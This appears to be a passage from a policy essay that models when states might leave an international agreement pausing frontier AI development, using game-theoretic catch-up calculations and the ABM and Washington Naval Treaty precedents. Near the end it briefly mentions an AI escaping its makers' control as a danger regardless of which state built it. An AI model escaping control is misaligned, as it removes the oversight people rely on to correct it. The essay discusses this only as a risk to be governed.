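Abraham and colleagues also consider a version with many rounds, where AGI might arrive in any round. If AGI is probably far off, the returns from AI in the meantime matter more, and the threat of a permanent race can keep both countries at the steady pace. The threat works only if each country can see what the other is doing.

Abraham and colleagues model identical countries and leave unequal payoffs and different perceptions of risk to later work, but their inequality can be extended to unequal starting chances. A country's gain from accelerating is proportional to the percentage points this adds to its chance of winning, and its starting chance matters only because it limits how many points it can add. With a prize of 8 and a cost of 2, accelerating has to add more than 25 points to be worthwhile. A leader with an 80 percent chance can add at most 20, so it holds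 back. A laggard with a 20 percent chance can add up to 80, so it gains from accelerating if that would add more than 25. As in Gan's model, restraint preserves the leader's advantage, and the laggard has more reason to abandon restraint.

### How the gap changes the race itself

In the games above, the danger of a contested race is the same whether the rivals are close or far apart. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let the danger depend on the gap. Each state starts with some capability and decides how much of it to give up for safety. The remainder is its performance in the race. The winner then tries to use the technology and either succeeds or causes a disaster that harms both states. A disaster is more likely if the winner gave up less capability for safety.

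How the states behave depends on what they know about each other and on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning. They compete less if they know they are far apart, but cut safety drastically to get ahead if they know they are close. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting safety a little then does more to improve a state's chance of winning.

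The pattern is clearest in the extreme case where the better performer always wins. The leader's safety level is then the capability gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Enmity is how much a state loses if its rival succeeds, on a scale from 0 to 1. The laggard's safety level is the leader's multiplied by one minus enmity. If enmity is 0.9 and the gap is 0.45, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the laggard 0.05, and the race is worth 0.5 to the leader and 0.05 to the laggard. If the gap widens to 0.9, the leader chooses complete safety, and the race is worth 1 to the leader and 0.1 to the laggard. A wider gap that both sides know about is therefore better for both.

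This matters for exit because it changes R. The model contains no agreement, and both states are always racing, but its race can represent what happens after one state leaves and the others respond. If the states know they are far apart, such a race would be less dangerous than Gan's fixed 40 percent suggests, so it would deter exit less. In Gan's formulas with equal shares, reducing the risk of a two-state race to 30 percent lowers the break-even chance from 68 to 63 percent. A race between close rivals would be more dangerous, which discourages leaving as long as the other side would still respond.

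Inspections under an agreement would tell each side more about the other's chips and models. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race is safer with such knowledge than with secrecy, except when the race is highly decisive. Their example of the danger of secrecy is the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of intercontinental missiles, perhaps hoping that the United States would give up. Instead, the US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. A government compares its break-even chance with the chance it thinks it has, and in this case the United States thought it was behind when it was ahead.

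Some laggards keep competing even when they know they are behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models rivals that can use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. A laggard that is not very capable, or not very hostile to the leader, waits unless it catches up. A laggard that is closer behind and highly hostile gambles, because using the technology early gives it a real chance of winning that it would otherwise lack. In Gan's formulas, a state that expects 20 percent of the control will leave for worse odds than one that expects 40 percent. But the state with 20 percent is also less likely to find any odds worth taking, so the laggard most likely to leave may be one that is only moderately far behind.

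## What a leader could gain by leaving

Gan assigns a single payoff to leaving when no other state responds. Whether a leader could gain that much depends on four claims: that it would be ahead from the first day, that its latent capacity would quickly turn into progress, that a lead of a given number of months would amount to more capability as time went on, and that the leader could use its lead before the others recovered.

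### Starting ahead

A leader that leaves the agreement can start on new work at once, while a laggard would first have to copy or rediscover what the leader already knows. The leader is also better placed if the other states respond by resuming development, because it would probably win the resulting race.

A leader that leaves the agreement gains whatever extra distance it can cover before the other states resume AI development. Its existing lead isn't part of that gain, because a pause that freezes every state preserves the lead. Under MIRI's cap, the leader may be ahead only in chips. The gain from leaving may also be smaller than it seems, because the other states' stock of chips keeps growing while they wait.

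Suppose two states have the same number of chips and are both at 0 on Gan's scale. One leaves the agreement and, at full speed, takes 18 months to reach 1, where AI surpasses every human scientist. The other restarts later and copies nothing. Gan's paper gives the equation for the full-speed path. The positions here and in the next examples come from putting other dates and assumptions into the paper's equations and do not appear in the paper itself.

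| Second state's response time | Its position when the first state reaches 1 | How much later it reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.89 | 11 days |
| 3 months | 0.71 | 5 weeks |
| 6 months | 0.52 | 10 weeks |

A month's head start shrinks to 11 days, so a state that leaves by surprise gains little over a rival with equal models and chips unless the rival responds slowly. A state already ahead in both can expect to gain more.

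### Turning chips into progress

The leader's chips are already running, and in the earlier example, 100,000 H100s would finish a run a hundred times larger than MIRI's limit in 29 days. A rival with few chips could not soon match that capacity. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report on whether a lead in AGI would last, gives fifteen months to five and a half years for a data-centre project and two and a half to six and a half years for a chip factory. These ranges include delays over permits and supplies, so they are much longer than the four months Finke gives for the fastest frontier data centre.

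Chips alone do not produce better AI, though. MIRI's draft restricts research as well as training, so after some years the leader's best engineers might have moved to other work, and nobody would have tried newer methods on a large scale. The leader could at least begin with training runs of a familiar size, since AI companies were already training models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP before any agreement. Under Plan A's pause, a shortage of engineers would matter less, because the leader's AI could do much of the research.

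### Why a six-month lead grows

As already noted, a laggard that stays six months behind on Gan's full-speed path is only at 0.29 when the leader reaches 1. A state's position F on that path after t months satisfies

10^(−F) = 1 − 0.492 × (2^(t/12) − 1)

When the leader finishes, that laggard is at month 12, where the right-hand side is 0.508. For a laggard seven months behind, which is China's average lag according to Epoch AI, the right-hand side is 0.25.

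The gap is so wide because most of the leader's progress comes at the end.

| Month | Leader's progress during the month |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.013 |
| 6 | 0.021 |
| 12 | 0.045 |
| 15 | 0.081 |
| 17 | 0.150 |
| 18 | 0.251 |

The leader makes as much progress in the twelfth month as in the first eleven combined. By then it has eight times as many chips as it started with, which makes its research 2.8 times as fast, and better AI multiplies that by ten, to 28 times its starting speed. A laggard six months behind has not yet reached any of the months of fast progress.

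Much of the effect depends on how much AI speeds up research, which nobody has measured at these levels. The next table varies that assumption but keeps the leader's time to reach 1 at 18 months.

| What grows over the 18 months | Laggard 6 months behind | Laggard 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, and research productivity tenfold | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Chips, and research productivity fourfold | 0.38 | 0.33 |
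| Chips only | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Neither | 0.67 | 0.61 |

If AI doesn't make research more productive, the laggard is more than halfway when the leader finishes. Sytsma uses 2025 work for the research group Forethought in which Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson suggested that automating AI research could make software progress three to six times as fast. Better methods now double the effective computing power of the same chips about every six months, and with that speedup each doubling would take one to two months. Their multiplier differs from Gan's research productivity, but it suggests that the fourfold row is at least as reasonable as the tenfold one.

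A real laggard would also copy the leader. In Gan's equation for the laggard, which includes this diffusion, the laggard's capability reaches about 0.36 by month 18. Its lag has shortened from six months to just under five, but the gap in capability has grown from 0.06 to 0.64. Leaving could help the leader slow the copying, for instance because a state outside Plan A would no longer have to publish its research. If secrecy halved the rate of diffusion, the laggard would reach only 0.22 and be almost eight months behind.

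More chips would help the laggard more than copying does. The leader's stock of chips doubles every six months, so a laggard that follows the same path six months later always has half as many. Nearland, the invented state that is six months behind but has as many chips as the leader, would be at 0.61 when the leader finished, even if it copied nothing. So the lead grows large only if the leader has many more chips as well as better models.

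### Using the lead before others recover

A gap of 0.71 on Gan's scale would also be brief. A laggard that repeats the leader's path reaches 1 six months later, so the leader has that long to secure a lasting advantage or move much further ahead.

A leader that left might gain a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give its first developer such an advantage only if it raised military capability in a sudden leap, because rivals could keep up with gradual improvement, and could defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. Progress might be sudden enough late in Gan's path, where half of it comes in the last three months. But if rivals can see such a leap coming, they have reason to sabotage or attack the project before it is finished. As James Fearon argues in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence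 Race and International Security* (2025), AGI would probably not make a first strike on a well-prepared nuclear power reliable, and a leader in a hurry could also lose its chip supplies or control of its own AI.

The other possibility is economic. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest, and sets out the Trump administration's aim of American dominance in AI. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) asks how far such a divergence could go. Once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, a country can spend its output on more of them, which then produce more output. Growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. In the essay's simplest model, a country that starts with output Y₀ has, after time t,

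Y = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where k sets the speed. Suppose one country starts with twice the output of another. By the time the larger one has grown tenfold, the smaller has grown by 82 percent, and the ratio between them has risen from 2 to 11. When the larger has grown a hundredfold, the ratio is about 100. Under ordinary exponential growth it would have stayed at 2.

Trade weakens this argument. Countries that trade freely grow together, so a leader would need more than half of world output, alone or with partners, to leave the rest behind. The United States has about a quarter, but Forethought thinks that share could rise to about 70 percent if AI did for the country what the Industrial Revolution did for Britain. No country makes everything it needs, and a sudden break in trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. Forethought considers that loss bearable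 if the economy is soon doubling at least once a year.

Forethought considers copying the most convincing objection to the idea that a leading country could outgrow the rest. Most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States, and American companies would compete to sell AI services there. German factories, for instance, would build new kinds of robots, which German engineers could take apart and copy. The essay tentatively concludes that a leading country could still outgrow the rest, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop copying. The White House's plan for dominance relies partly on exporting American technology, which would work against such an effort.

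A reader commenting on the version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong replied that leaks and spying would decline sharply once AI did the research, because no person would know the secrets any longer and it would be easier to stop AI systems from leaking than a whole industry of people. This is a good reply about research methods, but having AI do the research would do less to protect chips and robots that the leader has sold abroad.

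A leader that broke an agreement could also lose the partners it needed. Forethought thinks the most likely route to dominance is a bloc of the United States and its allies that extends today's export controls on chips. If the United States left an agreement against its allies' wishes, and they traded with the remaining members instead, those countries would together have three quarters of world output. In Forethought's simple model, where every country gets the same AI, they would outgrow the United States. A large lead in AI could reverse that, but the United States would have to keep its lead without its allies' help.

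### Whether a temporary lead lasts

Sytsma simulates how a head start in AI develops over time. The model tracks the gaps between two economies in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have. A gap in one area widens the others, because better AI spreads further, wider use teaches developers how to improve it, and the extra income pays for hardware. Copying and saturated markets narrow the gaps. Sytsma gives the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, then lets its initial advantage fade. He runs the model 4,000 times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges.

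| Head start | Runs in which the gap closes | Runs in which the leader has 100 times the laggard's income by year 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% | 39–46% |
| 6 months | 20–22% | 45–53% |
| 12 months | 20–21% | 46–57% |
| 24 months | 20–22% | 58–62% |

The lower figure in the last column is for economies where investment adjusts slowly, and the higher one is for those where it adjusts quickly. With a hundredfold gap in output, a leader that put a tenth of its income into hardware would spend ten times the laggard's entire output every year.

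These are shares of runs, not probabilities, and they depend largely on one input, the rate at which a lead in AI quality grows or shrinks by itself. Sytsma draws this rate evenly from −30 to +50 percent a year, so a lead feeds its own growth in roughly 2,500 of the 4,000 runs. A hundredfold gap resulted in 1,942 of those runs, but in only 82 of the other 1,500 or so. The length of the head start hardly affects whether the gap closes, although a longer one makes extreme outcomes more common. A few months gained by leaving could therefore matter a great deal if a lead feeds its own growth, but would seldom bring dominance otherwise.

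Even when a lead helps the leader pull further ahead, the hundredfold gap takes about ten years on average to develop. The model also assumes that AGI works reliably and can replace any human worker, and both assumptions favour whoever has more AGI.

### Ding's case for slow adoption

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks governments pay too much attention to who invents a technology first. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) covers three industrial revolutions, including Britain's rise and how the United States and Germany overtook it. Ding told Wang (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, that the countries that came out ahead were those that got general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, into use across their whole economies, and not necessarily those that monopolised the newest inventions. Ding calls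 this diffusion, by which he means adoption within a country rather than copying by a rival.

Major new technologies take a long time to put to use. In the South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding points out that electricity raised American productivity only four decades after the first dynamo, because it needed further inventions such as steam turbines. Ding and Allan Dafoe found that electricity also changed armed forces broadly but late, and mostly helped those that could draw on a strong electrical industry. If AI follows the same course, a leader that leaves and gets better models six months before anyone else will gain very little, because its rivals will have equally good models long before either side has finished putting them to use.

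The disagreement with Forethought is about whether AI can itself do the work of adoption. In Ding's cases, people had to redesign the factories, train the engineers and invent the missing parts. AI that surpasses human scientists might do much of this in a fraction of the time, which no earlier technology could, but it would still need machines, electricity and permission to build. The ten years in Sytsma's faster runs are much shorter than four decades, but twenty times as long as a six-month lead. The economic gain would therefore be decisive only if the leader kept extending its lead for years after leaving.

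### What the leader already has

A leader can get much of this without leaving. If Ding is right, a leader under MIRI's limits could spend the years of the agreement putting its existing AI into factories, hospitals and offices, and would end up stronger than a rival that had better models but used them less.

The leader is in a less comfortable position under Plan A, because if it complies, its lead shrinks as others learn from its published research. Leaving would stop that and let the leader reach the months of fast progress at the end of Gan's path.

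Gan's formulas give a rough idea of how much control the leader would have to win for leaving to be worthwhile. If an unanswered exit brings only a share s of the control instead of all of it, its value is 3.2 × s with the baseline risks and costs. Cooperation is worth 2.86 to a leader that expects 60 percent of the control, so leaving is better only if s is above 89 percent, even if the leader is certain that nobody will respond in time. If complying would reduce the leader's share to half of the control, as might happen under Plan A, the threshold would be 78 percent. It would be 77 percent for a government that expected to keep its 60 percent but put the risks of catastrophe at a fifth of Gan's figures.

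Those thresholds are high, and a lead that only made the country richer or its armed forces somewhat better would not meet them. The leader's temptation to leave therefore depends on the strongest versions of the claims about acceleration and power. A government that doubts either claim has little to gain by leaving, at least relative to its rival.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

Leaders sometimes leave for smaller gains. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles. A 1974 amendment limited each to one site with up to 100 interceptors. The treaty was meant to keep both sides open to retaliation, so that neither would dare to strike first or need ever more missiles to get through the other's defences. By 2001, when the United States announced its withdrawal, Russia had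 taken the Soviet Union's place in the treaty, but it was much poorer than the United States and could not have matched a large American programme.

President Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001 that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect six months later. He cited the threat of missiles from terrorists and rogue states, which had little to do with Russia. His administration wanted to test and deploy defences that the treaty banned, including mobile and sea-based ones.

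The United States put its first new long-range interceptor into a silo in Alaska in 2004 and had 44 in Alaska and California by the end of 2017. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty would have allowed a hundred, but only at a single site in North Dakota and not for a nationwide defence. The interceptors have hit their targets in little more than half of their tests. They might stop a few North Korean missiles, but Russia could easily overwhelm them.

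Russia's first response was mild. President Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. In May 2002, before the withdrawal took effect, he and Bush signed a treaty to reduce each side's deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200. On 14 June, the day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. START II had never come into force, so this removed no existing limit, but Russia kept the option of building the missiles best suited to overwhelming a missile defence.

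Russia's stronger response came much later. In March 2018 Putin presented a new heavy missile, a hypersonic glider, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed underwater drone, and described them as an answer to the American withdrawal. The first gliders entered service in December 2019. Some of this work drew on Soviet projects, so Russia might have built some of these weapons anyway.

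The United States left even though it had no prospect of a decisive lead over Russia. It correctly expected Russia to do little at first, and it wanted protection from third parties. A game-theoretic model of two rivals leaves out this kind of motive. A leader in AI might likewise leave because of a state outside the agreement, as in the case Finke considers, or because it wanted stronger AI to defend against criminals and terrorists. The other members would then have to judge whether a programme built for that purpose also threatened them.

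The comparison fails on speed, because interceptors do not help to design better interceptors, and so the American programme had no equivalent of the last months of Gan's path. Russia could also safely wait, because its existing missiles could still reach the United States, and it took more than sixteen years to show its full response. If a rival waited sixteen months after Gan's leader left, the leader would be two months from the top of the scale.

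## Whether a laggard could take the lead by leaving

A laggard that leaves must reach the permitted frontier, where the leader already is, before it can take the lead. Copying takes it much of the way but helps less as it gets closer, because less remains to copy. Meanwhile, the other members can restart their own development. This is a strong reason to doubt that a laggard with few chips could take the lead by leaving, but a much weaker one for a laggard that nearly matches the leader.

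### Why catching up slows down

Gan derives the laggard's catch-up time from a simplified race in which research does not accelerate. Suppose the leader stops when it is G₀ ahead. Each month the laggard covers a fixed distance a through its own research, and diffusion closes a share δ of whatever gap G remains. The gap therefore shrinks at a monthly rate of

a + δG

This equals δ × (G + a/δ), so the quantity G + a/δ decays exponentially at the rate δ. After t months,

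G + a/δ = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt)

The laggard catches up when G is zero. Putting zero for G and dividing both sides by a/δ gives

1 = (1 + u) × e^(−δT*), where u = δG₀/a

and so the catch-up time is

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ

The ratio u compares what the laggard gets from diffusion with what it gets from its own research at the moment the leader stops.

Two assumptions fix the numbers. The laggard was six months behind and keeping pace before the leader stopped. Its speed was then a + δG₀, so the six months equal G₀ / (a + δG₀). It also needs twelve months to catch up. Dividing the catch-up time by the lag gives

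(1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u = 12 / 6 = 2

which holds when u is about 3.9. The laggard thus starts with almost four times as much progress from copying as from its own research, and δ comes to about 13 percent a month, compared with 10.6 percent in Gan's full model.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that China would need twelve months to catch up if the United States halted.

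With these numbers, the laggard closes half the gap in 3.8 months and the rest in another 8.2. By the time it catches up, its speed has fallen to a fifth of its initial level.

### If the leader restarts

The leader could resume progress before the twelve months end. Gan's paper does not calculate how much of its lead the leader would keep after a shorter delay, but the equation above gives the answer for the simplified race.

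| Leader's response time | Share of the original gap that remains |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 84% |
| 2 months | 71% |
| 4 months | 48% |
| 6 months | 31% |
| 9 months | 12% |
| 12 months | None |

The laggard gains most in the first months, so the leader benefits a good deal from responding quickly. The figures also depend on the assumed lag. If the laggard had been four months behind and still needed twelve months to catch up, 60 percent of the gap would remain after two months and 35 percent after four. If it had been eight months behind, 77 percent would remain after two months and 57 percent after four.

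If the leader restarts at its old speed, the gap in the simplified race also returns towards its original size, and the leader recovers half of the lost ground in about five months.

The leader could stay ahead even if it restarted its research very slowly. A laggard that has drawn level has nothing left to copy, so it can pass the leader only if its own research is faster than the leader's. In Gan's full model, the laggard's own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's full speed. The leader stays ahead if it gives at least 0.86 percent of its computing power to making AI more capable, compared with 50 percent at full speed. But at 0.85 percent the laggard draws level just as the leader reaches the end of the scale, and at 0.5 percent the laggard passes the leader after about 20 months.

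Gan also considers a leader that does nothing for 36 months. The laggard passes it after 12 months, but the leader still finishes first, reaching 1 on Gan's scale in month 39.6. In the paper's equations, the laggard has only its own slow research to rely on once it is ahead, and it is at about 0.21 by month 36. The leader's chips have multiplied 64-fold by then, so the leader retakes the lead within two months of restarting.

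The laggard would still have been ahead for almost 26 months. Its lead would never have exceeded the progress a leader at full speed makes in its first ten months, but Gan sets the payoffs on the assumption that even a temporary lead can be decisive. If the outcome depends on who reaches the top of the scale first, this laggard's exit would not change it.

The others can speed up, and they can also slow the laggard. Gan finds that halving the rate of diffusion, for example through better security at AI companies, would lengthen the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Cutting the laggard's own research speed by a quarter, as a shortage of chips might, would lengthen it to 13.5 months. If the others could prevent all copying, the same equations give about 20 months.

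### Chips matter more than months

The analysis so far assumes that the laggard's own research is very slow. Gan also considers laggards with faster research, each still six months behind the leader. The table lists Gan's catch-up times and adds the share of the leader's chips that would give each research speed, and the longest the leader could wait before restarting at full speed and still reach 1 first.

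| Laggard's own research, relative to the leader's | Equivalent share of the leader's chips | Catch-up time | Longest the leader can wait and still finish first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% (baseline) | 1.7% | 12.0 months | 46 months |
| 27% | 8% | 9.1 months | 32 months |
| 42% | 18% | 7.6 months | 24 months |
| 71% | 50% | 6.0 months | 13 months |
| 100% | 100% | 4.4 months | 4.4 months |

From the top row to the bottom, the catch-up time falls by a factor of less than three, but the time the leader can safely wait falls by a factor of ten. The leader can wait for years against the baseline laggard, but only 4.4 months against one with equal chips, such as Nearland. If it waits longer than that, it never regains the lead, because the laggard is then ahead and both move at the same speed.

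A state that is already level with the leader moves ahead as soon as it leaves, so the argument that a laggard must first reach the frontier fails for it. An agreement may well create such states, because under MIRI's low cap or Plan A's public research, laggards can catch up while still members, as Evenland has. Only the leader's chips then protect its position, though in this case they do so fairly well. The leader has ten times as many chips as Evenland, which makes its research about three times as fast, so it could wait almost 28 months and still finish first.

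If two states are equal in chips too, the time each has to respond depends on how large a lead would be decisive, which Gan measures in months of full-speed progress. If a twelve-month lead is decisive, each state has twelve months to respond at the start of a pause, but if any lead is decisive, it has none. Similar rivals also need stricter inspections to deter secret violations. Gan finds that deterring a laggard that has as many chips as the leader takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring the baseline laggard.

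For states years behind, Gan gives a formula that leaves out copying:

T = 12 × log₂(1 + (1 − 2^(−L/12)) / κ)

Here L is the lag in months and κ is the laggard's research speed relative to the leader's, which is the square root of its share of chips. The formula gives these catch-up times, in months, if the leader stays halted:

| Lag | Equal chips | 10% of the leader's chips | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
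| 6 months | 4.4 | 11 | 24 | 40 |
| 1 year | 7 | 16 | 31 | 49 |
| 3 years | 11 | 23 | 39 | 58 |

Farland, three years behind with a thousandth of the leader's chips, would need almost five years. A state equally far behind but with as many chips as the leader would need only eleven months. The formula underestimates the time such a state would need, since it ignores how long engineers take to learn to use the chips. But it still shows that a shortage of chips delays a laggard more than a long lag does. For instance, a laggard 4.9 months behind with a quarter of the leader's chips gives the leader as much time to respond as one 11.6 months behind with equal chips.

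Copying would shorten these times, most of all for states that are far behind. In the simplified race, a laggard six times as far behind takes only twice as long to catch up, 24 months instead of 12, if it does as much of its own research and copies at the same rate as the closer laggard. A poor country with few engineers probably could not do that. Even if it could, the leader would have two years to notice and respond.

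A laggard could therefore take the lead only if it nearly matched the leader, especially in chips. Whether China is that close depends on its total stock of chips, which cannot be inferred from its seven-month lag or the size of its largest data centres.

### Whether the leader would restart

A response helps only if the leader is willing to make it. In Gan's game, the leader restarts only if a race is worth more to it than waiting, which means that

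(1 − p₂) × χZ > (c − d) + (p₂ − p₁) × Y

The leader restarts development if the control it would regain in a contested race, multiplied by the chance of surviving the race, exceeds the extra cost of development plus the extra risk to everything else it values. With Gan's baseline numbers, the first quantity is 1.2 and the second is 0.8, so the leader restarts.

The result reverses if a race is much more dangerous. At the 80 percent risk of catastrophe in Gan's simulation, the left side falls to 0.4 and the right side rises to 1.2, so the leader would rather wait. Expecting to do well in the race only slightly raises the risk a leader will accept. A leader that expects 80 percent of the control stops responding when the risk passes 67 percent, compared with 53 percent for one that expects half.

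The leader may not wait indefinitely, since in that simulation it becomes willing to restart after 6.1 months of safety research. If such research has the same effect while a laggard is already racing, waiting would do the leader little harm against the baseline laggard, which would still have about a third of the gap left to close after six months. But a laggard with equal chips would have taken the lead at 4.4 months, before the leader was ready to act.

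The leader's reluctance to restart would depend on a risk that nobody can measure. The 80 percent comes from a scenario in which one country developing AI at full speed has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan finds that if that chance were 25 percent, a race would carry a 28 percent risk and the leader would restart from the first day.

Gan's condition also assumes that waiting means giving up all control for good, which fits badly with the same paper's finding that a leader can wait three years and still finish first. A leader that understood this would be in less of a hurry to restart, and the laggard would gain less from the delay.

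A long agreement may make restarting more frightening. The AI Futures Project warns that computing power left unused for years could cause a very fast takeoff (a sudden surge in AI capability) once an agreement dissolves. To address this, *AI 2040* proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". If the agreement's collapse destroyed the chips on both sides, the leader would lose the chip advantage that lets it wait so long. It would still have the better models, but the race would depend on who could replace the chips faster.

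### What a notice period buys

Finke similarly compares how soon a laggard could catch up with how soon the members could respond. The recommended four months' notice would free the members to respond before an outsider with enough chips could finish a data centre and roughly catch up.

Four months is a short notice period for a treaty. Finke places it at the 28th percentile in a study of 86 international agreements. The calculation assumes that members cannot reliably foresee or prevent an outsider's build-up, so good worldwide tracking of chips would allow a longer period. Faster construction would require a shorter one, and Finke notes that a low limit on training might speed up construction, since the outsider would need only a small data centre.

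A laggard that is already a member may have its data centres running on the day it leaves, in which case the four months of construction give the others no protection. If the laggard gives notice, the others can give theirs the next day and everyone is free at about the same time. But if it stops complying without notice and the others wait out their own notice period, that period delays their response. After four months, the baseline laggard would have closed about half the gap, and one with equal chips would have nearly caught up. After the twelve-month notice period in MIRI's draft, the baseline laggard would have caught up too.

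Governments would probably not wait in such a case. A treaty could remove the doubt by releasing every member when one leaves.

### Breakthroughs and stolen models

Gan's laggard improves steadily, but real progress sometimes comes in jumps. A laggard that found a much cheaper training method might catch up suddenly instead of month by month.

The transformer, for example, cut the computation required about sevenfold. Suppose that each year a leader's chips quadruple, as in Gan's model, and methods become three times as efficient, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. A sevenfold saving then equals about nine months of the leader's normal progress. If a laggard six or seven months behind made such a discovery and kept it secret, it could pass a halted leader almost at once.

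Staying ahead would be harder. If the saving works like extra chips, it makes the baseline laggard's research about 2.6 times as fast, still only 35 percent of the leader's full speed. To match the leader, the laggard would need a saving of nearly sixtyfold. Differences that large occur between developers. DeepSeek-R1, for example, matched Grok 3 with about a ninetieth of the computation. But the leader can adopt a new method as soon as it learns or guesses how the method works, and it gains more from the method because it has more chips.

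The more serious worry is that a laggard can choose when to leave, and would naturally do so just after a discovery that shortened the time it needs to catch up. Estimates based on its normal rate of progress would then overstate that time. MIRI's restrictions on research might prevent some discoveries, but a small team working on new ideas is much harder to detect than a large data centre.

A laggard could also catch up by stealing the leader's best model. The AI Futures Project says that American AI companies are far from secure against other governments' spies, and that China might therefore obtain superhuman AI right after they do. Theft would bring the laggard level with the leader immediately, without the slow final months of copying. The laggard would then be in Evenland's position, and its prospects would depend on its own chips.

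### Japan and the naval treaties

Japan is the clearest historical case of a laggard leaving an arms agreement and then challenging the leader. The Washington Naval Treaty, whose text appears in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), limited Japan to 60 percent of the tonnage allowed to either the United States or Britain in two classes of warship. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons of capital ships, the largest gun-armed warships, while Japan could have 315,000. For aircraft carriers, the limits were 135,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 81,000 for Japan. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended limits to smaller ships.

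On 29 December 1934, Japan's government, which wanted naval equality, notified the American Secretary of State that it would end the Washington Naval Treaty. In *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, Hull (1934) defended "equality of security" against "equality of armament", arguing that countries with different defensive needs should not all have equal forces. He also noted that the limits would remain in force until the end of 1936, which left two years for negotiation.

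Leaving was a strange way for Japan to seek equality with the United States. American industry produced about nine times as much as Japanese industry, so a treaty that allowed Japan 60 percent of the American tonnage held the United States back far more than it did Japan. One member's notice of withdrawal ended the limits for all members, so Japan's exit also freed the United States to build more.

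The United States was slow to use that freedom. Walsh's *The Decline and Renaissance of the Navy, 1922-1944* (1944) describes how far the US Navy had fallen below its treaty limits. Between the Washington conference and the start of 1929, Japan laid down or funded 125 naval vessels and the United States 11. In 1934 Congress authorised building up to the limits but did not provide all the money, and most of the new ships replaced old ones. Congress first passed a law to go beyond the limits in May 1938, more than sixteen months after they had ended and almost three and a half years after Japan's notice. The law raised authorised strength by about 23 percent, and 28 senators and 100 representatives voted against it.

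Walsh chaired the Senate's naval committee and had long campaigned for a larger navy, so his account is not neutral, but the dates and votes support his complaint. The treaty had also barred new fortifications on many Pacific islands. Once it ended, the United States could fortify Guam, which a naval board called "practically defenseless". In February 1939 the House of Representatives refused to spend even $5 million on improving the harbour there.

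Japan used the interval well. In 1937 and 1938 it began building two large carriers, which later took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor, and two battleships of about 64,000 tons each, when the treaty had allowed no more than 35,000. It captured Guam within days of that attack and most of South-East Asia within months. Its leaders knew that the advantage would not last. On 1 November 1941 the navy minister told colleagues that the navy had a very good chance of success in the early battles, but that shortages and weak industry would begin to weaken it if the war went into a third year.

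By then the United States had begun to respond. In July 1940, a month after the fall of France, Congress authorised a further 70 percent increase in the fleet. A battleship or carrier took over three years to build, so many of the new ships arrived only in the middle of the war. By 1944 the authorised strength of the fleet was 5.3 million tons, almost five times what the treaties had allowed. Events in Europe and China prompted much of this programme, and the United States might have built faster or slower if Japan had been its only concern.

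The United States also stopped selling Japan scrap iron in 1940 and oil in 1941, in response to Japanese expansion in Asia. Japan imported about 90 percent of its oil, at least three quarters of it from the United States. The embargo weakened Japan but gave its leaders a reason to attack while they still had fuel. Restricting chip exports to a laggard could create similar pressure to act early, particularly if its existing chips were losing value each month as the leader built more.

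Japan's exit fits the pattern in Gan's model of a weak laggard and a slow leader. Japan gained a temporary local advantage, which the leader's greater capacity reversed years later, but that advantage still harmed the countries Japan invaded. If the United States took sixteen months to respond to an AI exit, the baseline laggard would likewise have time to pass it, though the United States could still recover. With the same delay against a rival that had as many chips as it did, the United States would lose the lead permanently.

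## What harm a laggard could do without taking the lead

A laggard's exit from the agreement can be decisive in three ways, only one of which requires the laggard to take the lead. It may win a decisive lead and impose its will on the others. It may cross a danger threshold, a fixed level of capability that is harmful whoever reaches it. Or its departure may make the agreement no longer worth keeping for the remaining members. The difficulty of catching up protects the others only against a decisive lead, since a state can cross a danger threshold while it is still far behind.

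### Dangers that do not depend on being ahead

A government with second-rate AI could still shut down an unsecured hospital network, and a virus designed with last year's AI would be just as infectious. An AI that escapes its makers' control is dangerous whether a leading or a lagging state built it.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner explains why dangers that don't require the most advanced AI are hard to contain. Frontier models take more resources every year, so a government worried about who will build the strongest AI can watch the largest computing clusters. But any particular ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, takes fewer resources to build over time, which makes it harder to keep out of the wrong hands. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until the traces in the soil of a large plot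 of land were enough.

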